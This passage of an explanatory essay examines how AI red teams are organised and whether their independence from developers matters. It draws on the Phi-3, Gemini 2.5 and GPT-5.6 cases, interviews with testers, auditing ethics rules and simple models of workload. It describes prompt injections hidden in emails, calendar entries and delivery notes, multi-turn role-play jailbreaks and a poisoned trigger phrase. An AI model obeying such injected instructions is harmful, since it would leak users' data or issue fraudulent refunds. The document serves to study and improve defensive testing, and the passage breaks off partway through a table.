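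This problem of training on the test affects the Phi-3 result, because the red team's findings shaped the training data and its prompts then supplied the test. A later operation suggests what such a score can miss. In August 2024 the red team tested a newer model in the family, Phi-3.5-MoE, in four languages. The model resisted well-known jailbreaks in all of them, but when testers led it into a role-play over several turns, it produced violent content, fake news and hate speech in every language.

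Google DeepMind researchers attacked Gemini 2.0 with automated prompt injections hidden in emails and calendar entries. For each of thousands of successful attacks, they produced a response in which the model ignored the hidden instructions and did what the user had asked. They then trained Gemini 2.5 on these pairs of attacks and responses.

The researchers first replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. This test seemed fair because the prompts involved software tools that the researchers had left out of the training. The researchers then let three attack methods adapt to Gemini 2.5. The table gives the share of attempts that stole a passport number.

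| Attack method | Email tool, used in training: Gemini 2.0 | Email tool: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar tool, not used in training: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar tool: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (attacks in ordinary language) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic (attacks in ordinary language) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search (strings of random-looking text) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

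The training lowered the attack success rate by about 47 percentage points on average across the six comparisons, and the random-looking attacks almost stopped working. But the best attack on the calendar tool was nearly as successful as before. Shi and colleagues write that without the adapted attacks they would have wrongly concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is. The adapted attacks came from the same three methods that had supplied the training data, so the researchers can't say how much the training protects against other methods.

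They ran these tests on the model alone, without the public product's further safeguards. Adding a warning to the prompt, for example, cut the 94.6% to 6.2%, but the researchers suspect that this defence is too closely fitted to their simple scenario.

OpenAI went further in separating training from testing when it used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, released in 2026. Wallace and colleagues warn that red-team datasets are small and that models quickly overfit to them, which means learning the attacks they contain and little else. They therefore trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also kept one dataset from each area of use out of training, along with one whole area, coding by AI agents. On these tests the model resisted more than half of the attacks, and 89% in the best case. When GPT-Red made new attacks on the model in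 scenarios from a 2025 public contest, less than 4% of attempts succeeded. The model also withstood all the attacks that human contestants had written for that contest.

These tests are better than replaying the training prompts, but an attack from an unfamiliar source could still be more successful. The fresh attacks came from the same attacker that supplied the training data. The human contestants wrote their attacks before GPT-5.6 existed, so they couldn't adapt them to it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red did not.

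### Close teams and distant ones

None of these companies compared a red team that works beside the developers with one that sends its findings from a distance. The GPT-Red paper comes closest to a controlled comparison, with an experiment in which OpenAI trained defending models against different attackers. Some of the attackers never changed, while another kept learning as the defender improved. On tests it hadn't trained on, the defender that faced the learning attacker became robust fastest and ended up the most robust. This supports using repeated rounds of attack and defence rather than a fixed set of attacks. But both sides were computer programs, so the experiment doesn't show whether human testers and developers should work side by side.

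There may be a benefit despite the lack of published evidence. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed industry cases and research, and they accept that companies may use red teaming effectively internally. They object to presenting it in public as a cure for every risk, which they say comes close to "security theater".

Microsoft's red team stayed apart from the people who trained Phi-3, while at Google DeepMind some of the same researchers designed both the attacks and the defences for Gemini. Both companies report large improvements, but the models, attacks and measures were all different, so comparing the 75% with the 47 points doesn't show which arrangement works better. A useful study would take similar products, give each red team the same number of hours, and let only some of the teams work with the developers. Outsiders who had seen neither the findings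 nor the fixes would then attack all the products.

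## What do people who do this work report?

Until someone compares close and distant red teams directly, the best evidence is testers' accounts of their own jobs, and there are few of these. Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024) wrote in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* that few researchers, if any, had studied AI red teaming itself, and that non-disclosure agreements often hide the work. Their group included Microsoft and OpenAI staff, among them the founder of Microsoft's AI red team, so the complaint comes partly from insiders.

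In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) come closest to addressing the question of drift. They interviewed 17 people in China who test generative AI, do research on testing it or manage its risks. Some interviewees attacked and repaired the same system in the same week. Two described superiors who wanted the defenders to win.

### Seventeen interviews in China

Ren and colleagues recruited participants through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked them to suggest others. This method, called snowball sampling, suits a small and secretive occupation, but people tend to recommend acquaintances, who may share their complaints. All the participants had dealt with harmful content produced by AI. The researchers turned away two people who tested AI for textile factories because their work concerned faulty cloth, not harm to users.

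The interviewers used the first two interviews to improve their questions. The other 15 make up the formal study, so several of its counts add up to 15. These interviews lasted 46 minutes on average, ranging from 26 to 102. The interviewers asked about a typical day, methods of attack, automated tools, and how people worked with other departments before and after they found a risk.

The participants' average age was 26. More than half had under a year of experience in the work, and the most experienced had four years. Only two were women. Of the 15 in the formal study, six dealt with AI risks at technology companies, five were university researchers, two worked for independent testing firms and two for government projects.

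Two coders each read five to ten transcripts and labelled passages with short descriptions. They discussed their disagreements until they agreed, and sorted the labels by whether they concerned the individual, the organisation or the technology. They drew their themes from the resulting 266 labels in 31 categories. This method is good for learning what kinds of things happen in a job, but it can't show how common they are. No one examined the red teams' findings, so the study has no measure of how well any team did.

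Ren and colleagues identify people by number. These are the ones whose accounts matter most here:

| Participant | Role | Red team's size | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3 | Tester inside a technology company | 10 | E-commerce |
| P5 | University researcher | Not given | Not specific |
| P7 | Outsourced tester | Varies by project | Varies by project |
| P8 | Outsourced tester | 6 | Varies by client |
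| P9 | Tester inside a technology company | 15 | Varies by task |
| P10 | Tester inside a technology company | 50 | Social media |
| P11 | Engineer who also does red teaming | 10 | Fashion |
| P13 | Outside expert for a university and a government | 10 | Not specific |

### Attack and repair in one job

P9 starts his day by reading about new AI technology and possible threats. He and his colleagues design tests, simulate attacks and watch how the system responds. He then writes a report and sends the relevant departments a list of problems and suggested improvements.

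P11's job includes more defence. Her team monitors an app's data and performance, and each day its members divide up the simulated attacks, each attacking a different part. Afterwards they work out "where and how to fix the problems". Ren and colleagues attribute this mixing of roles to short staffing, pressure to be efficient and the need to keep adapting to generative AI.

P9's case is mild, since many red teams suggest improvements. P11's independence is at greater risk, because she may test a repair that she helped to choose. But neither of them said that the job had changed, and a single interview can't reveal a change that the participant doesn't describe. P11's employer may have hired her to do both jobs from the start. To detect a change, researchers would have to follow a team for a year or two and record how its members spend their time.

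### Testing at the end

For 11 participants, red teaming began after the developers had built the software, and for the other four just before its release. By that stage, a serious finding can mean expensive rework and a missed launch date.

P11 tested an app that lets people try on make-up and clothes virtually. Her team simulated crowds of users flooding the system with odd commands and tried the app on weak network connections. At first the app didn't meet the standard for Apple's App Store, which put everyone under pressure. She said there was a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides, which is a mild sign that the red team had stayed independent of the developers.

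Ren and colleagues report that "organizational resistance", their term for the reaction to findings that take a lot of work to fix, is strongest when testers question the system's architecture or basic design. In the online shop, a manager two days from launch will probably welcome a report that the filter misses one suspicious phrase, which an engineer can add in an hour, but he will be less pleased to hear that the payment system never checks who placed an order. If this happens often, a red team that tests late may learn to look for flaws that are easy to fix, even if nobody tells it to. None of the participants said this had happened to them, but it would be hard for them to notice.

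### "Let the blue team win"

P7, one of the two outsourced testers, recalled that on the fifth day of an adversarial test, his boss hinted that the red team needed to "let the blue team win" to avoid a lot of trouble later. The boss had already implied at the start that the testers shouldn't be too harsh.

P7 also said that the blue team usually outnumbers the red team in a company's internal tests, and that the red team feels this as social pressure. In one government project, six junior red teamers tested a system defended by seventeen senior engineers. In another case, the whole red team was four part-time interns. An intern who wants a permanent job has a reason to go easy on a senior engineer's work.

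P8's team tested weather-forecasting software. They got in through a backdoor and paused the sensors linked to the AI system. They also generated false news of weather disasters, with some entertaining touches, and the leaders at first thought this might make good publicity on social media. Later the leaders were "furious" and ordered the team to stop the attacks. Several of them hinted that the team's approach was "unsustainable", and the team switched off the monitoring features its attacks needed. According to P8, the defenders could not fix the flaw, which lay in the system's architecture. Stopping the attacks therefore left the system as vulnerable as before.

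In the online shop's example of drift in candour, the pressure came from a developer at the next desk. P7 and P8 felt it from people above them who would have to deal with the consequences of a bad result. Neither said that he had grown fond of the developers or rewritten a finding, and P7 didn't say whether his team acted on the hint. But a team that stops attacking will find fewer problems, even if it doesn't soften the findings it reports.

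Both men were contractors, so hiring outside testers doesn't remove the pressure. It may even increase the pressure, because a testing firm wants the client's next contract. That matters for the outside evaluators AI companies have begun to invite in.

This testimony comes from only two people, both on the testers' side. P8's leaders might say they stopped the attack because people were relying on the forecasts, which would be a good reason not to let anyone pause sensors. A written agreement on what the team could touch might have settled the matter in advance.

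P7 also described how the red team gained ground. His team wanted to flood a model with misinformation but couldn't find enough convincing material on the web. He had ChatGPT rewrite each false report in many versions, and his colleagues adopted the method. Eventually the red team led the exercises instead of the blue team. Better tools can apparently make up for some of a small team's disadvantage in numbers. However, 11 of the 15 participants had high hopes for automated red-teaming tools but didn't trust the ones on offer enough to rely on them.

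Low status makes it harder for testers to resist pressure, and worn-out junior staff are poorly placed to tell a product director that a launch should wait. Ren and colleagues describe red teaming as marginalised labour. Students, recent graduates and women do much of it, and most of their employers offered no formal psychological support for people who look at violent or pornographic output all day. P3 said that men in her team who disliked testing for pornography left or moved to other work, and that managers gradually gave that testing to women.

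### When someone else picks the targets

A red team can lose its freedom even when it doesn't work closely with developers. P13 tested a government chatbot using a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms that government agencies and monitoring firms had compiled. His task was to write prompts and see whether the chatbot reproduced any of the terms. P10 checked a bot that comments on social media posts. His group of four divided up a keyword list, and their discussions didn't go beyond the assigned words.

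Testers in this position can honestly report everything they find and still miss most of what could go wrong. Ren and colleagues call the attitude behind such lists "organizational mediocracy", meaning a company does just enough to keep regulators away. P3 said her company would not be the least compliant in AI safety, but it aimed to be the second least. The keyword lists partly reflect Chinese regulation, so this finding may apply less well elsewhere, but other countries have their own checklists, which companies can treat the same way.

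P13's manager also steered the testers away from known attacks. He told them to use their imagination, because the engineers would already have fixed any weakness documented online. The red team could have checked this assumption in an afternoon. Microsoft found gaps in its Phi-3 models partly by trying publicly available jailbreaks.

### The claim that closeness makes attacks predictable

P5 described drift in thinking most clearly. He said that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for bugs that follow from the training, "getting into their defense trap and being less creative". Ren and colleagues count this as a form of "organizational inertia", in which a red team finds little because its surroundings discourage a thorough search rather than because the system is safe.

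The idea is plausible, and it matches the shop's testers who kept inventing new chat attacks and forgot the delivery notes. But P5's remark is weak evidence that inside knowledge makes red teams worse. The paper lists him as a university researcher but later uses him as an example of industry practice, so it is unclear whether he was describing years spent beside developers or something he had observed from a university. Nobody counted how many kinds of attack close and distant teams tried, and P5 didn't say which attacks the close teams missed. His remark is a good reason to make that comparison.

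Ren and colleagues saw a similar narrowing when experts were consulted in place of users. A company building an AI therapist asked psychologists to guide its training, and they supplied questionnaires from clinical practice. The questionnaires were sound, but people who received them from the AI were often confused or dissatisfied, and many grew impatient with the length. The psychologists knew their patients well but had little experience with how people use chatbots.

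### Why the researchers still want testing to start earlier

Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development, from early design to monitoring after release, despite reports that closeness to developers weakens red teams' attacks.

The researchers' main reason for involving testers earlier is that late changes are expensive, and a company is reluctant to abandon choices it has already paid for. An objection threatens much less if a tester raises it during design. The researchers also expect colleagues to see red teamers as less disruptive when the system is still changing anyway, which would make the job less emotionally straining. Finally, longer involvement would let testers take part in user research. When the interviewers asked whom they were protecting, the testers gave vague answers such as teenagers, or people who easily believe others.

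The recommendation addresses the pressure on P7 and P8 better than it addresses P5's worry. A red team that joins at the design stage will spend more time with the developers and have more chances to absorb their reasoning. To counter this, Ren and colleagues propose bringing in members of the public, who can think of other threats, and using lists of known risks to spot what the team has neglected. But they also report that defenders who see such a list in advance strengthen the system against those risks. The lists would work better if the red team kept part of its plan secret.

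All 15 people in the formal study tested late, so none of them could compare late testing with early testing. The interviews support the claim that late findings meet resistance. It is reasonable to infer that early findings would meet less, but the interviews don't provide direct evidence of this.

### Practitioners who prefer to test late

Other practitioners think red teaming should come late. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 26 interviews and on observation at three public red-teaming events. Most interviewees thought red teaming worked best before release but after the other assessments. One, identified as Will, said that organisations with mature security do it once all the assessment work is over. Another, Pravin, preferred a late stage because by then everyone knows what the application is for. Jasmine, who works on AI safety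 in industry, said her team tests only major releases because a full exercise for every change of settings would be expensive and slow down experiments.

Part of this disagreement comes from how people use the term "red teaming". Will said much of what AI companies call red teaming is routine checking they should have done before release anyway. He reserved red teams for "the stuff you haven't considered". Someone who uses the term this way can favour both early testing and late red teaming. At the online shop, the missing check on who placed an order was visible in a diagram. The red team couldn't have tried the thief's attack with thirty accounts during design, though, because it needed a working refund limit and a working alert.

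Even a test late in development can come too early to show how people will use a product. David, who audits algorithms, told Singh and colleagues that people trying to break a product don't behave like people using it, and that the more important evaluation comes after release. He wanted an exercise of imagination before release and a study of how the product affects real users afterwards. Ren and colleagues also proposed continuing to test after launch, although David wasn't worried about resistance from managers.

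Singh and colleagues also help to explain why many red teamers don't regard closeness to developers as a problem. An outside auditor must have no conflict of interest with the organisation under audit, and she loses her independence if she puts its interests first. Nearly every internal red team would fail that standard. Red teamers often consider it part of their job to improve the organisation they attack, and they place more weight on thinking critically and questioning routines that everyone else has stopped noticing. By their standard, a tester can eat lunch with the developers every day and remain independent, provided that she still thinks of attacks they haven't considered. However, she is poorly placed to judge whether she meets this standard.

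Most of the interviews that Singh and colleagues quote date from 2023, when companies had only recently begun to red-team chatbots. Opinions about timing may have changed since.

### Capture before AI

Micah Zenko heard similar complaints from military and corporate red teams for his 2015 book *Red Team*. In The Parallax interview *Why cybersecurity's future may be in the hands of the devil's advocate*, he said that a red team must be independent enough to avoid being "institutionally captured", and called this a very delicate balance. He also said that a red team needs a senior leader who wants it, because otherwise it won't get the money, time or access to do its job.

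Zenko described ways to weaken a test without asking the testers to hold back. A company can define the test so narrowly that it becomes pointless. Or someone can warn the defenders, who then install new intrusion monitors or remind staff about phishing just before the attack. The red team tries as hard as ever and honestly reports that it didn't get far. P7's boss could have achieved the same result this way without speaking to P7.

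Zenko objects to companies testing their own defenses: "You can't grade your own homework." He told The Parallax that when companies ask their own defenders to play the attacker, many cannot conceive of harming their colleagues, and some excellent network builders have no sense of how to act maliciously. The first problem comes from loyalty, but the second is a matter of temperament and would exist even if the attacker and defender had never met.

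Six months after the book came out, Zenko was gloomier about leaders in *Five Red Team Insights for Leaders and Practitioners*. He wrote that they all claimed to value dissent but remarkably few cultivated it, and that almost no employee would speak frankly in front of the boss about how the organisation worked. He added that companies spent freely on studying their competitors and often nothing on examining themselves. He meant these remarks mainly for red teams that challenge plans and decisions, and thought them less useful for penetration tests. AI red teams do some of each. It is much easier for a manager to dispute that an answer was harmful than that a tester took £1,000 from the shop.

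### What the Defense Science Board saw

In 2003 the chairman of the Defense Science Board called the record of the US defence department's red teams "mixed at best". The board's case studies give examples of both capture and too much distance.

P8's story resembles Millennium Challenge, a large military exercise in 2002. The organisers billed the exercise as an experiment in which the opposing force would have some freedom to act as it liked. That force's commander later raised concerns about how the exercise had gone. The Defense Science Board concluded that it had been more of a demonstration than an experiment, because the organisers had orchestrated events in a way that prevented free play.

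Officials from the command responsible for such experiments gave the board much the same argument that Ren and colleagues make about AI. They wanted red teams to join earlier, before people had committed large sums and "egos / careers" to a concept. The board agreed that organisations too often call for a red team only after major problems have arisen. But it also warned, as the AI study does not, that a red team that arrives too early and criticises too heavily can kill a promising idea before anyone has developed it.

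The missile defence programme had tried different degrees of separation between its red and blue teams. Some red teams hardly spoke to the blue side. They described countermeasures that an enemy might build, and their work tended to have little effect on the programme. Another project used small groups of young officers and civilians, most with recent engineering degrees, who were given no classified information. They designed countermeasures using commercial software and electronics and often built them, and several of these countermeasures worked in flight tests. After more than a dozen missions, the Defense Science Board still couldn't tell whether the project had much influence on missile defence. This is the opposite of P5's worry, since these teams kept their imagination but it isn't clear that anyone used what they found.

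A third kind of red team looked for weaknesses in the missile defence system itself, and needed a continuous and detailed exchange with the people building it. The board's impression was that this exchange had been difficult to achieve and sustain, despite good intentions. Even an organisation that worries about its red team and developers becoming too close may therefore have to work hard to keep them in close enough contact.

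The Navy combined access with independence for about thirty years. In the early 1970s it set up a programme to find ways the Soviet Union might threaten American missile submarines. The red team had access to the details of the submarine programme and was free to criticise it. It answered to a senior official outside that programme's management, who could order corrections. It also had stable funding and highly competent people. The Defense Science Board considered these principles a major reason the red team programme lasted so long.

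A red team's long life doesn't prove that it finds more flaws, and the board published no figures on whether it does. The Navy's team also had an advantage that AI testers often lack. It used physical principles to judge threats, asking for example whether a technology could detect a submarine, and left cultural and political questions aside. An admiral who disliked the answer could ask for another calculation, whereas a product director who dislikes a finding about a chatbot's tone with teenagers can say that he reads the conversation differently.

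## How does a red team's work shift from attack to defence?

P11, the engineer who tested the make-up app, had a job that combined attack and defence. A tester who starts out only attacking can end up doing both. She reports a flaw, suggests a mitigation, helps to build it, retests it after every release and finally becomes responsible for it. Each step is reasonable at the time. This sequence is an inference, since the interviews by Ren and colleagues didn't record such a change.

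### One flaw, five steps

In March a tester at the online shop gets a refund by writing in a delivery note that a supervisor has already approved it. She reports the flaw, with the exact wording and the number of times it worked. Fabian and Rosenblatt say Google's AI red team also shares its results with the teams concerned, and that these results inform Google's research, development and security spending.

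The developers ask the red teamer how she would fix the flaw. She suggests extending the shop's manipulation filter, which reads only chat messages, to the order record. It would be odd for her to refuse to answer, since she has spent a week on this flaw. She knows that blocking the word "supervisor" won't help, because she also got a refund by quoting an invented policy number.

In the third step, the developer who maintains the filter needs examples of malicious notes to train it on, but he has never written an attack. The red teamer writes 200 in two days, which would have taken him two weeks. She also helps him choose how suspicious a note must look before the filter blocks it, so she has now built part of a defence.

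The shop retrains the assistant every month, and any retraining could make it easier to fool again, so somebody has to check. She does it because she already has the notes and a script for sending them. She spends an hour sending them after each release, and the filter stops nearly all of them. Self-review begins at this fourth step, because she is judging work she helped to make. Even if she is honest about the results, she may learn little from them, because she tests the filter with notes like the ones it was trained on.

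By autumn, customers are complaining. When one wrote "my supervisor has approved deliveries to the loading bay", the assistant refused him a refund the shop owed. Customer service sends the complaints to the tester because she knows the filter best. She makes it less strict and is now responsible for it. Her colleagues notice when it annoys customers, but nobody notices when it lets a thief through. When the red team plans its next exercise, she marks delivery notes as covered.

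No manager decided to move her to the blue team. She could easily have stopped after making her suggestion, but once she had helped to build the filter, someone else would have had to learn how it worked if she stopped. Every month of retesting made her harder to replace.

### How retesting uses up the week

A simple model with invented numbers shows how fast a whole team could shift from attack to defence. Suppose six testers have 240 hours a week between them and start by spending all of it on attacks. Every 40 hours yields one finding. Each finding then permanently adds one hour of work a week, because someone on the team has to retest the fix and support the developers who maintain it.

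In the first week the team makes six findings, so in the second week it has 234 hours left for attacks. Those hours yield slightly fewer findings, which add slightly less work. Each week's attack time is the previous week's minus one fortieth:

attack hours after n weeks = 240 × 0.975^n

After four weeks the team still has 217 hours for attack work, and probably nobody is worried. After 27 weeks it has 121, about half of what it started with. After a year it has 64, and it makes fewer than two new findings a week while looking after about 176 old ones.

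Hiring more testers doesn't slow the decline in attack time. Twelve testers would make twice as many findings and take on twice as much upkeep, so their attack time would also halve in 27 weeks. The rate of decline depends only on the ratio of a finding's weekly upkeep to the time it takes to make one, which here is 1 to 40.

Fabian urges red teams to build attacking agents, but producing findings faster also makes upkeep grow faster. Suppose an agent cuts the attack time per finding from 40 hours to 10, while each finding still needs an hour of upkeep a week. The team makes 24 findings in its first week, but the time it has for attacks halves in under seven weeks. A team that automates its attacks therefore needs to automate its retesting too, or hand it to someone else.

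If the developers take over most of the retesting, the red team's upkeep might fall to a quarter of an hour a week per finding. Attack time then shrinks by 0.625% a week and takes about 111 weeks to halve. After a year the team still has 173 hours a week for attacks and has made about 267 findings, compared with 176 when it did all the upkeep itself.

But the developers now have to spend the other three quarters of an hour on each of those 267 findings, which comes to 200 hours a week, or five full-time people. No shop would pay for this, so the developers would have to run old attacks automatically with each release. This is easy when a program can check the result, for example whether the payment system issued a refund. Checking advice about cleaning products is harder to automate, because someone may have to read the answers.

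The team can also retire old findings. If it stops retesting each one after 26 weeks, but does all the upkeep until then, its attack time falls to about 124 hours in the first half-year, recovers, and settles near 145. In general it settles at 240 / (1 + L/40) hours, where L is the number of weeks before retirement, so waiting a year leaves about 104 hours. With retirement, attack time levels off instead of declining steadily, but the team may miss a flaw that comes back. That risk is small when the developers have changed the design, for instance by making the payment system check who placed an order. It is larger when they only trained the model to resist an attack, since later training can weaken that resistance.

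The model assumes that every finding creates the same amount of work, that the team never refuses upkeep, and that testers keep finding flaws at the same rate. Testers would probably find the easy flaws first, so findings would become scarcer. Upkeep would then build up more slowly, and the team would keep more of its attack time but find fewer flaws in it. The model also treats retesting only as time taken from attacks, although a fix that stops working unnoticed can do as much damage as a flaw nobody has found.

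### The rule auditors follow

Accountants have rules for a similar problem. An auditor checks a company's accounts on behalf of people who rely on them, but the auditor's firm may also want to sell the company other services, such as setting up the software that produces the accounts. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) says self-review occurs when professionals evaluate or rely on work that they or their firm did earlier.

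ACCA's *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026), the ethics code of a professional body for accountants, contains the 2025 edition of IESBA's international code. Before an audit firm sells a client another service, it must check whether the results could become part of, or affect, the accounts or financial controls that the firm will audit. It must also check whether the audit team could then evaluate or rely on the firm's own work. If both are possible, there is a threat of self-review.

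For a "public interest entity", such as a bank, an insurer or a company whose shares the public can trade, the firm must then refuse the work. IESBA accepts no safeguard as sufficient in these cases. The five steps at the shop would look like this to such a company's auditor:

| Step | The tester at the shop | The auditor of a listed company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reports that delivery notes can trick the assistant | May discuss weaknesses that come up in the audit |
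| 2 | Suggests that the filter read the order record | May recommend improvements, if the company's managers decide what to do |
| 3 | Helps to build the new filter | May not build IT systems, including cybersecurity systems, that affect the accounts or financial controls |
| 4 | Retests the filter after each release | Should never be in this position, because of the ban on step 3 |
| 5 | Becomes responsible for the filter | May not take responsibility for a control at any audit client, listed or not, because that is management's job |

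The ban starts at step 3, although a suggestion can also give its author a stake in the result. IESBA recognises that advice may create a self-review threat, but makes an exception for advice that arises from the audit itself.

The code describes the danger in its discussion of internal audit, a company's own checking of its controls. If an audit firm also does internal audit work for a client, its audit team may later use the results without evaluating them properly, or with less scepticism than it would apply to outsiders' work. This is a professional body's judgement about how people behave, and the code doesn't cite measurements to support it, but it does fit the case of the tester who marked delivery notes as covered.

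NIST's catalogue of computer security controls, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CA-2 (01) Control Assessments*, similarly requires that independent assessors do not "assess their own work".

### Where the comparison with auditors fails

A red team's suggestions for repairs are a large part of its value. An auditor's essential job is to give an opinion on the accounts, but a red team that reports only that an assistant fell for a trick leaves the developers to guess which repairs would stop a determined attacker. Brunner and colleagues gave Google's machine-learning red team four roles, and only one was "adversary". Another was "data provider", which made collecting and maintaining evidence on how well defences worked part of the team's job.

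Investors can't check a company's accounts for themselves, so they have to trust the auditor. Developers can often check a red team's finding by running the attack again, so if a tester breaks a filter she built, her finding is as good as anyone else's. But if she attacks the filter for a week and reports that it held, the developers can't tell whether it is strong or she ran out of ideas. The auditors' rule against checking one's own work therefore matters most when a red team finds nothing, which is also the result a company is most tempted to quote before a launch.

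No in-house red team can fully meet such standards, because NIST bars independent assessors from acting as employees of the organisation they serve. A company that wants its own testers has to accept a narrower rule, that the people who built a defence are never the only ones to judge it.

### The case for doing both jobs

Suppose the online shop has only two engineers, who build the assistant, defend it and attack it when they have time. Strictly separating attackers from defenders would leave the shop with no red team. An engineer who does both jobs can find a flaw and fix it the same day without writing a report. She also learns when a fix blocks legitimate refunds, because she hears from the affected customers.

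Sometimes it would be wrong for a tester to just record a finding and wait for another department to act. P14, an engineer who also worked as a red teamer at a company building an AI therapist, told Ren and colleagues that when someone testing the system showed signs of distress, his team first offered to talk face to face, then arranged for a counsellor to follow up. He saw this as a duty because the users were helping to test the product.

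P14's red team had 20 to 30 members, so combined roles aren't confined to tiny organisations. P4, by contrast, was an engineer who doubled as a red teamer in a team of four. A team that small has a strong case that it must combine roles. A company with 30 red teamers can usually find someone who didn't build the defence, so it needs a better reason for letting the builder test it alone.

IESBA also relaxes its rule when less is at stake for the public. If the client is not a public interest entity, the auditor's firm may work on its IT systems, provided the firm addresses the threat of self-review, for example by using people outside the audit team. The firm may also keep such a client's books if the work is "routine or mechanical", requiring little or no professional judgement. By analogy, a shop that risks losing £50 at a time can tolerate more overlap than a company whose model answers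 millions of people.

Some of a tester's work is routine too. Anyone, including the person who wrote the filter, can send a fixed set of 200 delivery notes and count the refunds, because the count doesn't depend on their opinion. Deciding whether those notes are still the right ones takes judgement, so someone other than the filter's author should do it.

### When the combination becomes harmful

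Combined roles become harmful when nobody is left to attack the defence afresh, which can happen when everyone able to attack it has also built or adjusted it. At the two-person shop, one engineer might write the refund alert while the other attacks it, and they can swap for the next defence. If they write the delivery-note filter together, neither can look at it as an outsider would.

It can also happen because the people who could attack the defence no longer have time. Suppose a third employee, who had no part in the filter, has eight hours a week for attacks, and her findings take as long to make and maintain as those in the model. After 27 weeks, maintaining her earlier findings leaves her about four hours a week for new attacks, so a finding that used to take her five weeks now takes ten. The shop releases a new version of the assistant every month, so each version is replaced before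 she has finished attacking it.

An organisation can check for both problems by listing its defences and, beside each one, naming someone who did not build or adjust it and who has attacked it with methods of their own choosing since its last important change. A defence with no name beside it has had no independent test since that change, however often its builders have retested it. One attack by a newcomer can supply a name for a while. Similarly, when an audit firm has done earlier work for a client, IESBA treats the threat as dealt with once another firm has audited a period in which the client used the results of that work.

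At the two-person shop, the line for the delivery-note filter would be blank from the day the filter went live, even if both engineers tested it every month and it passed every time.

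## Does inside knowledge sharpen or narrow a red team's attacks?

A newcomer who attacks the delivery-note filter has no work of her own to defend. A briefing from its developers may save her weeks of guessing, but it may also lead her to overlook what they overlooked. Inside knowledge should therefore help a tester miss fewer flaws, but it should also make the flaws she does miss more likely to be ones the developers missed too. Whether the company gains depends on the size of each effect.

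### What a tester can find from inside

A tester with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and study its outputs. White-box access also gives her the model's internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, logs and other material surrounding the model. The flaws in this table are illustrations from the online shop.

| Access | What the tester has | A flaw she could find in the refund assistant |
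|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The chat window and everything else a customer can use | The assistant believes a false approval in a delivery note |
| White-box | The model's weights and its internal activity as it answers | A phrase no ordinary customer would type makes a refund far more likely |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, logs and design documents | The payment system never checks who placed an order |

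Black-box testers have too many possible inputs to try. Suppose a thief has poisoned the training data so that one four-word phrase makes the model issue a refund. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^16 such phrases, and testing them all at a thousand a second would take about 317,000 years. A tester who could read the training conversations could search them for phrases that appear suspiciously often before a refund.

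*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) also argues, in general terms, that results depend on which techniques the evaluator uses to draw out a behaviour, because sampling can't cover the input space efficiently. If evaluators can use only the released product, its safeguards may hide what the model can do, and query limits may leave them with too few results for reliable statistics.

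White-box access, which includes access to a model's weights, lets a tester search for attacks in a more directed way. She can calculate how a small change to an input would affect the output and use the result to choose her next attempt. She can also train a copy of the model further to see whether a behaviour that safety training had suppressed comes back. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need this kind of access.

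*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box tests as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because their results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. Documents can be wrong about that behavior. The shop's design document might state that the payment system checks who placed an order when nobody ever wrote the check. A tester who trusts the document would miss this flaw, but trying to claim a stranger's refund would expose it. This is a good reason to keep testing from outside, but it isn't an argument against deeper access. Both sides of this debate argue mainly from what each method makes possible, rather than from counts of the flaws that similar testers found with different access.

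Access is also separate from employment. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines it by what an investigator can obtain, whatever her institutional role. A contractor may have the model's weights while an employee has only the chat window. So testers who work alongside a system's developers don't necessarily know more about it than testers who don't.

### How the search narrows

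A developer who briefs a tester gives her facts and opinions together. Knowing that the shop's filter skips order records helps her attack. But if she also accepts the developer's opinion that nobody would bother to defraud the shop through its returns labels, she won't try an attack that uses them.

The developer's facts can also narrow the tester's search, because he can only tell her what he remembers. All seven ideas from the afternoon with the refund assistant's developer began with something he had drawn or mentioned. Suppose the courier's computer also writes a status line into each order, and he forgot to mention it. The tester would have left with plenty of ideas and no reason to look for another route. Someone who had ordered a mug and watched the tracking page might have noticed the line. This narrowing can happen at a first meeting, before the tester has any loyalty to the developers.

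Over several months she may also pick up the developers' vocabulary. If the team files every problem under "fraud" or "offensive language", advice about mixing cleaning products has no obvious place, and she may not think to test for it. Her thinking might drift in this way, though almost the only direct evidence from AI teams is P5's remark about testers who fall into the developers' "defense trap".

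### The trade-off in numbers

A short formula shows when the narrower search outweighs the better knowledge. Let d be the probability that the developers miss a flaw, and r the probability that the tester misses it. Let c be the correlation between their misses. If c is 0, knowing that the developers missed a flaw tells you nothing about whether the tester did. If c is positive, she tends to miss what they miss, and if it is negative, she tends to find it. The probability that both miss the flaw is:

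dr + c√(d(1−d)r(1−r))

The first term, dr, is the probability of a joint miss if the two misses are independent. The square root is the product of two standard deviations, √(d(1−d)) for the developers and √(r(1−r)) for the tester. Correlation is covariance divided by this product, so multiplying c by the product gives the covariance, which is the probability of a joint miss in excess of dr.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the refund assistant has 100 flaws and the developers miss 30 of them, so d = 0.3. An isolated tester misses 60, and her misses are independent of the developers'. A paired tester misses only 30, but her misses are partly correlated with theirs.

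| Tester | r | c | Flaws she finds | Flaws she finds among the 30 the developers missed | Flaws nobody finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 0.6 | 0 | 40 | 12 | 18 |
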